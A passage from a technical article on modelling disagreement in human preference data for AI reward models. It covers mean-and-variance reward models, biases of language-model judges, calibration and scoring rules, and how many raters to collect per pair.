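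The single-score models that Zhang and colleagues trained had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.49. Values below 0.5 mean that the score gaps tended to be slightly larger on contested pairs than on pairs with an agreed winner. Under the same formula, accurate predictions of the vote shares would produce smaller gaps on contested pairs, so these models apparently hadn't learned which pairs divide people.

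### Mean-and-variance reward models

A mean-and-variance model describes each response with two numbers instead of one. The mean, μ, is the value that people place on the response on average, and the standard deviation, σ, is how much that value varies between them. If the values follow a normal curve and are independent for the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

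where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Suppose A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the formula predicts that 96% of people prefer A. If both are 1.4, it predicts 60%.

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proposed this kind of reward model, train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They emphasise that σ represents variation caused by hidden context, so it needn't shrink with more training data.

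The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both sets, its input doesn't include the criterion used for each pair. They calculated the share of the variation in value that the responses explained. It was 0.89 for a mean-and-variance model trained only on the helpfulness data and 0.77 for one trained only on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for one trained on both. The method had detected a conflict between criteria that weren't labelled in the data. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about this work, Hadfield-Menell (2023) considers such detection the main use of the method, because developers who see a high variance know to look at their data more closely.

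But choices between A and B don't determine the mean and variance uniquely. Fang and colleagues show that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every prediction unchanged. Since raters compare only responses to the same prompt, this number could differ from prompt to prompt. A larger standard deviation for a poem than for a necklace reply therefore wouldn't show that the poem divides people more.

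Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels that record whether each response is above a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above the low threshold and 16% put it above the high one, its scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 1. But in their experiments the extra labels came from other reward models and language models, so the variances may not reflect how much people differ.

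Zhang and colleagues instead use the strength of the raters' preferences. They treat a difference in value of less than 0.5 as a tie, a difference between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Suppose two responses have the same mean value. If the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.4, the model predicts that 79% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% significant preferences in each direction. A plain vote would be 50-50 in both cases, but the graded labels show whether raters are mostly indifferent or strongly divided.

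They also account for raters valuing similar responses similarly, and train the model to match the whole distribution of labels for each pair. They treat a pair as more likely to be contested if the means are close and the standard deviations are large. For HelpSteer2, they train another model to predict the share of raters who will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and treat responses likely to get both 1s and 5s as divisive.

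| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Mean and variance, trained on choices | 53.3% | 0.55 | 57.4% | 0.57 |
| Mean and variance, trained on graded labels | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Predicted shares of scores 1 to 5 | n/a | n/a | 65.9% | 0.65 |

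The mean-and-variance model trained on graded labels predicts individual raters' choices as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models and is better at finding contested pairs. The version trained only on choices, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, is much less accurate. Zhang and colleagues point out that this version ignores ties and the strength of preferences.

An AUROC of 0.65 is still modest, since the detector would rank an uncontested pair as more contested than a strongly contested one in about a third of comparisons. The model also learns only from recorded labels, so we can't tell from a high variance whether people have opposing preferences or answered carelessly.

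A normal curve can also be the wrong shape for a set of scores. If half the raters give a story 1 and half give it 5, the curve peaks at 3, a score nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human scores often cluster or polarise like this, and introduces a reward model whose predictions can have several peaks. Its predictions have several peaks more often when raters disagree more about a response.

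Another option is to use several reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes finding a small set whose combined choices match the vote shares, without knowing which rater cast which vote. In the example with three responses, a function that ranks them A-B-C, weighted 60%, and one that ranks them B-C-A, weighted 40%, together reproduce all three vote shares exactly, which no single set of scores can do.

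### Language models as judges

Many evaluations use a language model as a judge in place of a human rater or a reward model. The judge reads two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge pairs of responses from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with a prompt from the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, and counted how often it picked a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
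|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 73% | 65% |
| Raters agreed on a tie | 43% | 52% |
| Raters disagreed | 74% | 57% |
| Raters disagreed strongly | 76% | 65% |

The judge identified many ties but was as decisive on strongly contested pairs as on pairs that annotators agreed on. It may have answered as a single rater would, since someone with a clear preference picks a winner even when others disagree strongly. This becomes a problem when a benchmark treats the judge's choice as everyone's preference.

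When MultiPref raters disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a possibly harmful request, the judge preferred compliance in 68% of cases and refusal in 18%. When both responses were refusals, it favoured those that suggested seeking professional help and disfavoured those that plainly said the chatbot couldn't comply. A developer who chose a cautious policy, such as refusing whenever some users would want a refusal, would consistently lose points.

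Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in WildBench, a benchmark in which a language model judge scores responses to real user requests. They used their model of score shares to find the 50 prompts most likely to divide people, about 5% of the benchmark. In 21 of these, the responses differed over whether to comply or refuse, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, one chatbot asked the user what they meant, and it lost in five.

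Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. This would stop a judge from favouring one reasonable policy over another. It would also remove many creative writing requests, where they found that preferences often diverge, so a chatbot's score would depend less on how well it handles them.

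## Scoring a reward model against the distribution of labels

A developer can keep divisive pairs in a benchmark instead of removing them, and score the reward model on how well it predicts the vote share. The reward model gives each response a score, so the developer first has to convert the two scores into q, the predicted probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers response A.

### From a reward gap to a probability

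The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability, but only if the scores are in the right units. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) shows that the formula is a special case of a more general model, with the scale of the randomness in people's choices set to 1. A reward model trained on majority labels may produce gaps that are too large for that scale, and the scores of one trained to predict ratings from 1 to 5 need not be in Bradley-Terry units at all. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore recommends an extra calibration step for anyone who needs reliable probabilities from reward scores.

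The most common such step is temperature scaling, which divides every gap by the same positive number, T:

q = logistic((r_A − r_B) / T)

A gap of 1.6 gives a forecast of 0.83 when T is 1 and 0.60 when T is 4. Changing T never changes which response has the higher score, so it doesn't affect pairwise accuracy.

The developer chooses T by finding the value that makes the raters' votes on a separate set of pairs most probable. Suppose a reward model has a gap of 3 on every pair in this set, and 80% of votes go to the response with the higher score. The best T is then about 2.2, which turns a gap of 3 into a forecast of about 0.80. The pairs shouldn't come from the training data, where the model's gaps are often larger because it has already learned the labels, or from the test data, because the model would then be tuned to the votes it is tested on. Without this step, differences in the scale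 of the models' scores would partly determine their leaderboard rankings.

When raters disagree, fitting T to majority labels makes the forecast too high for individual votes. Suppose the higher-scoring response in the example wins the majority on 95% of pairs. The best T for the majority labels is then about 1.0, which gives a forecast of 0.95, but only 80% of individual votes favour the higher-scoring response.

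*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo et al., 2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that majority labels always push the temperature too low in this way. For one image classifier, tested on photographs labelled by about 50 people each, the best temperature was 2.03 with majority labels and 3.18 with the full label distributions. In the paper's simulated data, where one group of items split people 70-30, fitting the temperature to majority labels lowered the calibration error against those labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error against individual votes from 6.26% to 9.64%.

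The developer doesn't need many votes on each pair to avoid this. Tao and colleagues found that one randomly chosen vote per item worked as well as the full distribution on all their datasets. A single vote gives little information about its own item, but minority votes still appear in the right proportion across the whole set.

A single temperature shrinks every reward gap by the same factor, so it can't help a model distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones. At T = 3, the average gaps Zhang and colleagues found in HelpSteer2, 1.57 on agreed pairs and 1.34 on strongly contested ones, become forecasts of 0.63 and 0.61.

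### Log loss, Brier score and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the penalty that developers use to train Bradley-Terry models: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If a share p of the population prefers A, the average penalty is

log loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the vote, where a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0. Raters who prefer A contribute (1 − q)² each, and the others contribute q². The average is

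expected Brier = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= p − 2pq + q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term in the last line is the model's error, which is how far its forecast is from the true vote share. The second depends only on the raters, so no model can reduce it. It is 0 if they are unanimous and 0.25 if they are evenly split.

When two reward models are scored on the same votes, the second term is the same for both, so any difference between their expected Brier scores comes from the first. With enough pairs, a developer can therefore compare the models using one vote per pair, without knowing the vote share for any pair.

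Log loss divides in a similar way. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, write it as the entropy of the raters' votes, which no model can change, plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This measure is zero when q equals p and grows without limit as the model's probability for a response that some raters chose approaches zero. Singh and colleagues warn against swapping p and q because, they say, the swapped version is lowest when a model puts all its probability on the majority's choice. Their reason is wrong, since the swapped version is also zero only when the two distributions match. But their advice is still sensible, because the swapped version penalises a model less for ignoring the minority.

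Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, which means a model gets its best expected score by forecasting the true probability rather than exaggerating it.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares p and q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the reward model's forecast and the annotators' vote share is zero when the two match and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, so one terrible forecast can't dominate the average. But it needs a good estimate of the vote share. If a developer has only one vote per pair and treats it as the whole distribution, the forecast with the best expected score for a 60-40 pair is about 0.66 rather than the true 0.60.

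The table applies all three scores to the necklace item, assuming that 60% of the population prefers A.

| Forecast for A | Agrees with majority label | Brier | Log loss | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 0.3625 | 1.23 | 0.097 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.50 | Tie | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 | No | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.020 |

Majority accuracy counts both of the first two forecasts as correct. On the Brier score, the forecast of 0.95 adds 0.35², or 0.1225, to the 0.24 due to the raters' disagreement. The forecast of 0.40 favours the response that most raters rejected, but it does better than 0.95 on all three scores because it is closer to the true share.

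Log loss is much more sensitive than the Brier score to rare votes against a confident forecast. Suppose a model gives the correct sum in the arithmetic item a probability of 0.9999, and one rater in a hundred clicks on the wrong response. That vote has a log loss of 9.2 but a Brier score of slightly less than 1. The Brier score is therefore safer when a dataset probably contains some labelling errors.

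### Calibration and item-level match

A set of forecasts is calibrated if, among all pairs with a forecast of 0.8, 80% of votes go to A, and likewise for every other value. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort forecasts into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, take the absolute difference between the average forecast and the share of votes for A in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it.

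A model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If a developer randomly decides which response in each pair to call A, then A gets about half of all votes, and a model that always forecasts 0.5 has a calibration error of about zero even though it hasn't distinguished between any two responses.

A less obvious failure is closer to what reward models do. Suppose annotators are unanimous on half the pairs in a test set and split 60-40 on the other half, and a model always forecasts 0.8 for the majority's choice. The model is calibrated, because 80% of all votes go to the majority's choice, but every forecast is 20 points off the actual vote share for that pair.

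| Model | Calibration error | Distance from vote share | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Forecasts 0.8 for the majority's choice | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Forecasts 1.0 or 0.6 correctly | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The Brier score distinguishes these models because its first term is the squared error on each item. AUROC could also show that the second model doesn't identify which pairs are contested, but it wouldn't show how far off the forecasts are.

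Calibration also depends on the mix of pairs. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) points out that a judge calibrated on one set of comparisons may not be calibrated on another, for example after a developer chooses which new pairs to collect. If four-fifths of the new pairs in the example are contested, only 68% of votes go to the majority's choice, so the forecast of 0.8 is overconfident. A model that correctly predicts the vote share for each pair would stay calibrated on any mix.

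### Why majority labels mislead about calibration

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that a model that predicts the exact vote share for every item, and so should count as perfectly calibrated, is scored as miscalibrated if the benchmark uses majority labels. On a set of pairs where annotators split 60-40, for instance, this model gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.6. That choice always matches the majority label, so the model has 100% accuracy with 60% confidence, and its calibration error is 0.4. To eliminate the error, it would have to predict 1.0, as if no annotator had disagreed.

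Baan and colleagues tested expected calibration error (ECE) on ChaosNLI, a collection of natural language inference items with 100 votes each. Its creators had picked items on which at most three of five earlier raters agreed. A hypothetical oracle that predicts the observed vote shares had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the task, had a lower, and therefore better, ECE of 0.14, although its predictions were much further from the vote shares.

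Temperature scaling nearly solved the problem by the usual measure, cutting RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but Baan and colleagues found that the share of probability its forecasts put on the wrong labels fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. For a choice between A and B, this share is the distance between q and p. Scaling left fewer very bad forecasts, but also fewer that matched the votes almost exactly, because the single temperature also made the model less confident on items it had predicted well.

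Forecasts made from 20 of each item's 100 votes came far closer to the full distribution than RoBERTa did. The comparison is slightly unfair to RoBERTa because those 20 votes are also among the 100 used for scoring, but the difference is too large for this overlap to explain.

Baan and colleagues suggest two further measures. One compares how the two distributions rank the labels, and the other compares their entropy, which measures how evenly the votes are spread. Entropy has a weakness for reward models, since a forecast of 0.4 has the same entropy as one of 0.6. A model could therefore predict exactly how divided people are about the necklace replies but get the majority's choice wrong.

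These results concern tasks where people label text, but the argument also applies directly to preferences. It holds wherever a developer knows that raters disagree and still treats the majority's choice as the only correct one.

### Training on label distributions

If a vote share is a better test than a majority label, it might also be a better training target. Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on three datasets, using either each item's majority label or its full label distribution. Training on the distributions reduced KL divergence by 32% for ambiguous photographs, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for ratings of politeness. (The paper gives 32% as the average, but in its results this is the largest of the three reductions.) Accuracy against the majority label was about the same on two datasets and rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI.

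Some of the gains in accuracy from training on label distributions may come from better majority labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) point out in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* that collecting more votes also corrects some of these labels. To separate this effect from that of the distributions themselves, they trained models on the new majority labels as well as on the full distributions, using images of handwritten digits. The distributions still helped, mainly by improving calibration on difficult images.

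### Judges trained to predict vote shares

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, applied the idea to preferences between chatbot responses. They trained language model judges to write the probability that response B is better than A, with or without reasoning first. The judges don't give each response a score, so they don't use the Bradley-Terry formula.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of allocating 50,000 votes. In the first, a judge learned to reproduce the vote share on 5,000 prompts with ten votes each. In the second, it trained on 50,000 prompts with one vote each and received a reward of 1 − (q − y)², or one minus the Brier score, where q is the vote share the judge reports for B and y is 1 if the vote was for B and 0 otherwise. They prove that the judge earns the highest expected reward by reporting the true vote share, even with only one vote per prompt.

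They tested the judges on 1,000 other prompts with ten votes each. The first numerical column below shows the mean squared difference between the forecast and the vote share.

| Judge | Mean squared error | Agreement with majority | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, untrained | 0.116 | 81% | 0.129 |
| Gemma, temperature scaling | 0.084 | 81% | 0.083 |
| Gemma, trained on vote shares | 0.097 | 83% | 0.097 |
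| Gemma, trained with Brier reward | 0.076 | 87% | 0.088 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, untrained | 0.178 | 74% | 0.210 |
| Qwen, temperature scaling | 0.117 | 74% | 0.153 |
| Qwen, trained on vote shares | 0.114 | 83% | 0.134 |
| Qwen, trained with Brier reward | 0.089 | 86% | 0.102 |

The Brier reward gave the lowest mean squared error for both judges. It also made them less sensitive to the order of the responses. Qwen gave consistent verdicts in 90% of cases when the researchers swapped the two responses, up from 65% without training.

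Temperature scaling has the lowest calibration error for Gemma, contrary to Li and colleagues' claim that their methods beat every alternative on all measures. It also has a lower squared error than training on vote shares, although it adjusts only one number. Developers should probably try it before anything more elaborate.

Even the best judge makes large errors. Its mean squared error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical error of about 28 percentage points, such as predicting 60% for a pair with an 88% vote share. Sampling error in the ten votes accounts for at most 0.025 of that mean squared error.

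Li and colleagues probably calculated the Brier scores from a single label per pair. If they had used the same ten votes, subtracting the mean squared error from the Brier score would leave the same amount of rater disagreement for every method. For Gemma, the remainder varies from 0.018 with the Brier reward to 0.039 with temperature scaling. If they also used a single label per pair for the ECE, that column has the problem that Baan and colleagues describe, and the mean squared error is the better guide.

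Li and colleagues conclude that many prompts with one vote each are more useful than fewer prompts with ten votes each. That is plausible, since more prompts cover a greater variety of requests. But the two arms also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from spreading the votes over more prompts.

The biggest limitation is that the votes came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, rather than from people. It chose between the responses while playing a randomly selected persona. A judge that matches the vote shares has learned how Gemini's choices vary across personas, which may differ from how people disagree.

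Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to label blurred digits for which a model had already produced label distributions. On about a third of the images, people's most common label differed from the model's. Classifiers trained on the model's distributions learned them easily but didn't become uncertain about the images that people were uncertain about. This is a reason for caution, but it is only indirect evidence about personas, because judging digits is very different from choosing between chatbot responses.

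Li and colleagues ran one test with human votes, on 1,000 items from PandaLM that three experts had each judged. Gemma trained with the Brier reward agreed with the majority on 73% of items, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This suggests that the training carried over to human preferences to some extent, but the researchers used only majority labels, so the test doesn't show whether the judge can predict how divided people are.

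### Calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2

In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) extend calibration from single labels to rankings, and apply it to existing reward models. They use RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses and one is correct. To get a probability that a response is the best of the four, they use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists:

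P(A is best) = e^r_A / (e^r_A + e^r_B + e^r_C + e^r_D)

(The formula in their paper has plain scores in place of the exponentials. That works only if the scores are positive, which Bradley-Terry scores needn't be.)

Well-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate. The correlation was strongest in the categories for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance come in degrees, so a model's confidence can follow the quality of a response, whereas one small error can make a mathematical answer wrong.

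Their calibration error is measured against a correct answer, so it shows whether a model's confidence is justified but doesn't measure disagreement between people. The researchers don't describe fitting a temperature, so the error also depends on the scale of the scores, and a model with a poor result might need only a different temperature. A model that gave all four responses the same score would have a calibration error of zero, because each response would get a probability of 25% and one in four is correct. Calibration is therefore informative here only alongside accuracy.

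According to the theoretical part of the paper, a reward model can forecast preferences between pairs of responses correctly and still be wrong about which response people like best. This matters to developers who use reward models to pick the best of several responses. Suppose people are equally likely to hold each of the six possible rankings of A, B and C, but a model gives a probability of 1/3 each to A-B-C and C-B-A, and 1/12 to each of the other four. Its forecast for every pair is 50-50, which is correct, but it puts the chance that B is someone's favourite at 1/6, when the true figure is 1/3.

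### Distances used in shared tasks

Researchers outside reward modelling have more experience with scoring models against label distributions. In the Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions, held since 2021, teams predict how raters' labels vary on the same datasets. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference, and none contains preferences between chatbot responses.

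The first task was to predict the label distribution for each item, and the second was to predict what each rater would choose. The three best teams on the first task predicted each rater's choice separately, then added up the predictions to get the distribution.

Earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the organisers dropped it after Rizzi and colleagues showed in 2024 that it has counterintuitive properties. For instance, a perfect forecast in the necklace example has a log loss of 0.67, while a forecast of 0.6 on a unanimous item scores better, at 0.51. Subtracting the entropy of the votes would remove this problem, but the organisers instead chose two distances that are zero whenever the distributions match.

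For unordered labels they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and observed shares. For graded scales they used Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far each vote would have to move along the scale. Suppose every rater says that A is "much better", at one end of a six-point scale. Predicting the neighbouring grade gives a Wasserstein distance of 1, and predicting "B is much better" gives a distance of 5. Manhattan distance is the same for both mistakes. Wasserstein distance would suit preference data like HelpSteer2-Preference. However, its maximum depends on the scale, so results from different datasets aren't comparable.

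When there are few raters, scoring by absolute distance can reward exaggerated forecasts. If 90% of people prefer A and a developer asks five of them, the observed share will most often be 100%. A forecast of 1.0 then has an expected error of 0.10, while the correct forecast of 0.9 has an expected error of 0.12. The Brier score on the individual votes does not have this problem. The irony dataset has about five votes per item, and one of the two teams that tied for first place on it had trained its system directly on absolute differences.

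The best systems predicted label distributions better than a baseline that gave every item the same distribution. The lowest average distance was 0.42 on irony, against 0.52 for the baseline, and 0.75 on sarcasm, against 1.17. But several teams did no better than the baseline on at least one dataset. All the raters in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether the systems could predict labels from new raters.

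One of the four datasets was VariErr NLI, in which Weber-Genzel and colleagues let raters reconsider their labels. The competition used only the first-round labels, so the target distributions include labels that raters later withdrew their reasons for. Systems earned credit for predicting these labels as well as the defensible ones.

### From a forecast to a response

Even a good forecast only describes what people would choose. A chatbot has to give some response, so a developer with a forecast of 0.6 still needs a rule for deciding which one to give.

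Suppose 60% of users prefer the long reply about the necklace and 40% prefer the short one. Always giving the long reply suits 60% of users, while choosing at random in those proportions suits only 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Predicting the distribution accurately is therefore no reason to choose replies at random from it. If giving the long reply to someone who wants the short one is three times as bad as the reverse, the long reply is the better choice only if more than 75% of users prefer it.

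All these rules need the vote share, and a majority label is the same for a 55-45 split as for a 95-5 split. As Li and colleagues note, a developer can still get a single verdict by applying a threshold to the probability. However, the predicted probability doesn't show how serious each kind of wrong verdict would be, since votes alone rarely show how strongly people feel.

Better forecasts may not change a chatbot's behaviour. Fitting a temperature doesn't change the order of the scores, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring of several candidates will pick the same one as before. Better forecasts do help the developer see when the choice is contested, which might lead them to ask users what they want.

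The objection to scoring a reward model against vote shares is stronger when some votes are mistakes. If 20% of raters choose the wrong answer to a sum, the best forecast of their votes gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8, but a good reward model should give it a probability close to 1. Developers should score the model against the correct answer when a question has a checkable one, and use vote shares only for pairs on which careful, informed raters still disagree.

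## How many raters to ask, and what to ask them

Most preference datasets have between one and five votes on each pair of responses, which is often too few to tell whether people are evenly divided or clearly favour one response. If people are evenly divided, three raters will all choose the same response 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³). One dissenter is also enough to split the vote on a pair with a clear favourite.

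| Raters | Unanimous on a 50-50 pair | Unanimous on a 60-40 pair | Split on a 90-10 pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 28% | 27% |
| 5 | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 65% |

Suppose raters in general are split 50-50 on half the pairs in a collection and 90-10 on the other half. To remove contested pairs, a developer asks three raters about each pair and keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. About a quarter of the pairs she keeps are 50-50 pairs, and about a quarter of those she discards are 90-10 pairs.

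With ten raters she will almost never mistake an evenly divided pair for a unanimous one, but she will throw away most of the 90-10 pairs, because a larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter. She would do better to count the dissenters and call a pair contested when at least three of the ten are in the minority. This rule will flag 89% of the 50-50 pairs and only 7% of the 90-10 pairs.

### Correcting for the size of the panel

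Small panels also make a good reward model look bad. If m raters judge a pair, their vote share p̂ typically differs from the population's share p by √(p(1 − p)/m). On a 60-40 pair, this difference is 28 percentage points with three raters, 22 with five and 5 with 100. A model that correctly forecasts 0.6 will therefore seem wrong by these amounts.

For squared error, we can work out how much of the apparent error comes from sampling. If q is the model's forecast, then on average

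(q − p̂)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)/m

The first term on the right is the model's real error. The second is the sampling error, which we can't calculate directly because we don't know p. Replacing p with p̂ gives too small a figure, since small samples look more unanimous than the population, and p̂(1 − p̂) is on average only (m − 1)/m times p(1 − p). Dividing by m − 1 instead of m makes up for this:

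corrected squared error = (q − p̂)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(m − 1)

In the necklace example, three of five raters chose A, so the correction is 0.24/4, or 0.06. It lowers the squared error of a 0.95 forecast from 0.1225 to 0.0625, and that of a 0.60 forecast from 0 to −0.06. A negative squared error makes no sense for a single pair, but the developer should keep it when she averages over many pairs. It offsets pairs where the raters' split was, by chance, far from the population's, and rounding it up to zero would make the average too high.

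The correction depends only on the votes, so it is the same for every model and doesn't change their ranking. It matters when a developer wants to know the actual size of a model's errors or to compare datasets with different panel sizes. On 60-40 pairs, a perfect model has an uncorrected squared error of 0.08 with three raters and 0.0024 with 100.

The method needs at least two votes per pair, because with one vote the correction is zero divided by zero. It also assumes the raters are a random sample of the population. Suppose the same five people judge every pair, and four of them happen to like short replies. Their votes will then favour the shorter reply more often than the population's would, and adding more pairs won't cancel this out.

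### Ceilings on accuracy

Disagreement limits accuracy as well. If a benchmark compares the model's choice with the label of one randomly chosen rater, the model does best by picking the response that most people prefer. Its expected accuracy on that pair is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the share of people who prefer the first response. On three pairs with vote shares of 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5, no model's expected accuracy can exceed 75% unless it is given information about the rater, such as her liking for short replies.

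Using the majority label of a small panel raises the ceiling only a little, because the panel's majority often differs from the population's.

| Vote share for A | Best accuracy against one rater | Best accuracy against a majority of three | Average ceiling estimated from three votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 84% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Mean | 75% | 78% | 85% |

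The last column shows the estimate of the one-rater ceiling from taking the larger of p̂ and 1 − p̂ for each pair. Three raters can only split 3-0 or 2-1, so the estimate for any pair is at least 67%, even if the population is evenly divided. A developer who used this estimate would put the average ceiling at 85% when it is really 75%, and might spend months trying to raise a model's accuracy above what any model can reach.

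The agreement rate between two raters, by contrast, underestimates the ceiling. On the same three pairs, two raters agree 100%, 62.5% and 50% of the time, or 71% on average. A model can beat this by always choosing the more popular response, whereas a rater sometimes holds the minority view. Still, if two raters agree a fraction a of the time on average, the ceiling lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

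The labelers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If we ignore ties, the highest possible accuracy in predicting one of their labels is between 73% and 84%, depending on whether the disagreement is concentrated in a few pairs or spread over all of them. A reward model with 75% accuracy on such labels might therefore be close to the maximum or nine points below it.

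### More pairs or more raters per pair

A developer who can pay for 1,000 votes could collect one vote on each of 1,000 pairs or ten votes on each of 100. Some scores are averages over individual votes, such as the Brier score or accuracy against each rater's label. For these, the sampling variance of the result is

V_pairs/N + V_votes/(N × K)

Here N is the number of pairs and K is the number of raters per pair. V_pairs measures how much the model's expected score varies between pairs, and V_votes measures how much its score varies between votes on the same pair. With a fixed budget of N × K votes, the V_votes term stays the same however the developer divides them. The V_pairs term shrinks as N grows, so one vote per pair is best.

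This assumes new pairs cost nothing to prepare. If preparing a pair costs as much as nine votes, for example, and the two variances are equal, three votes per pair would be best.

The answer can be very different for scores that compare whole distributions. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated evaluations with various numbers of items and raters, using simulations fitted to real datasets in which people had labelled comments for toxicity, chatbot conversations for safety, and tweets about jobs. In each simulation, one imaginary model was better than another, and the researchers checked whether the evaluation could show this at p ≤ 0.05.

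The table gives the smallest budget that worked and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that budget. Total variation is half the Manhattan distance, so for a choice between A and B it is the distance between q and p.

| Dataset | Votes needed for accuracy | Raters per item | Votes needed for total variation | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (2 labels) | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
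| D3code, offensiveness (2 labels) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| DICES, safety (3 labels) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Jobs, question 1 (5 labels) | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 (12 labels) | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

When the metric was accuracy against the majority label, it was usually better to label many items with one or two raters each. The exception had twelve possible labels. It probably needed more raters per item because a few votes spread over twelve labels often don't show which label is most common. A choice between two responses has only two or three possible labels, so its results should be closer to those in the first three rows.

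In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a later article based on these results, team members Korn and Welty (2026) write that the usual one to five raters per item is often not enough. They say that developers often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 votes can be enough if developers divide them well.

The advice needs some care, because 1,000 votes at 120 per item cover only about eight items, and 250 votes at 240 per item cover just one. Eight items can't represent the requests that people send to a chatbot. A reward model that is bad at judging poems would pass if none of the eight involved a poem. In the simulations, the best number of raters per item also changed when the researchers looked at the width of the confidence interval instead of statistical significance. For total variation, panels of one to ten raters gave the narrowest intervals.

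Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked their results on newly collected data, and that their simulator doesn't cover models that forecast probabilities. None of their datasets contains preferences between responses.

Large panels probably help when measuring total variation, because with few raters much of the measured distance is sampling error. With squared error, a developer can subtract the sampling error, and two votes per pair are then enough to estimate a model's average error over a large collection, but not to identify which pairs are contested. A sensible compromise would be to collect one or two votes on most pairs and ten or more on a smaller random sample.

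### Choosing one answer or marking every acceptable one

Adding raters doesn't help if the form leaves out the answer they want to give. Suppose 60% of raters choose A over B when they have to pick one. Any of the following populations could produce that result.

| What people think | Choose A | Accept A | Accept B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accept only A; 40% accept only B | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| 60% accept only A; 40% accept both but prefer B | 60% | 100% | 40% |
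| Everyone accepts both; 60% prefer A | 60% | 100% | 100% |

A chatbot that always gives A will fail 40% of its users in the first population and none in the other two, though some people there would have preferred B. This difference matters to a developer choosing a response, but forced choices would not reveal it, however many the developer collected.

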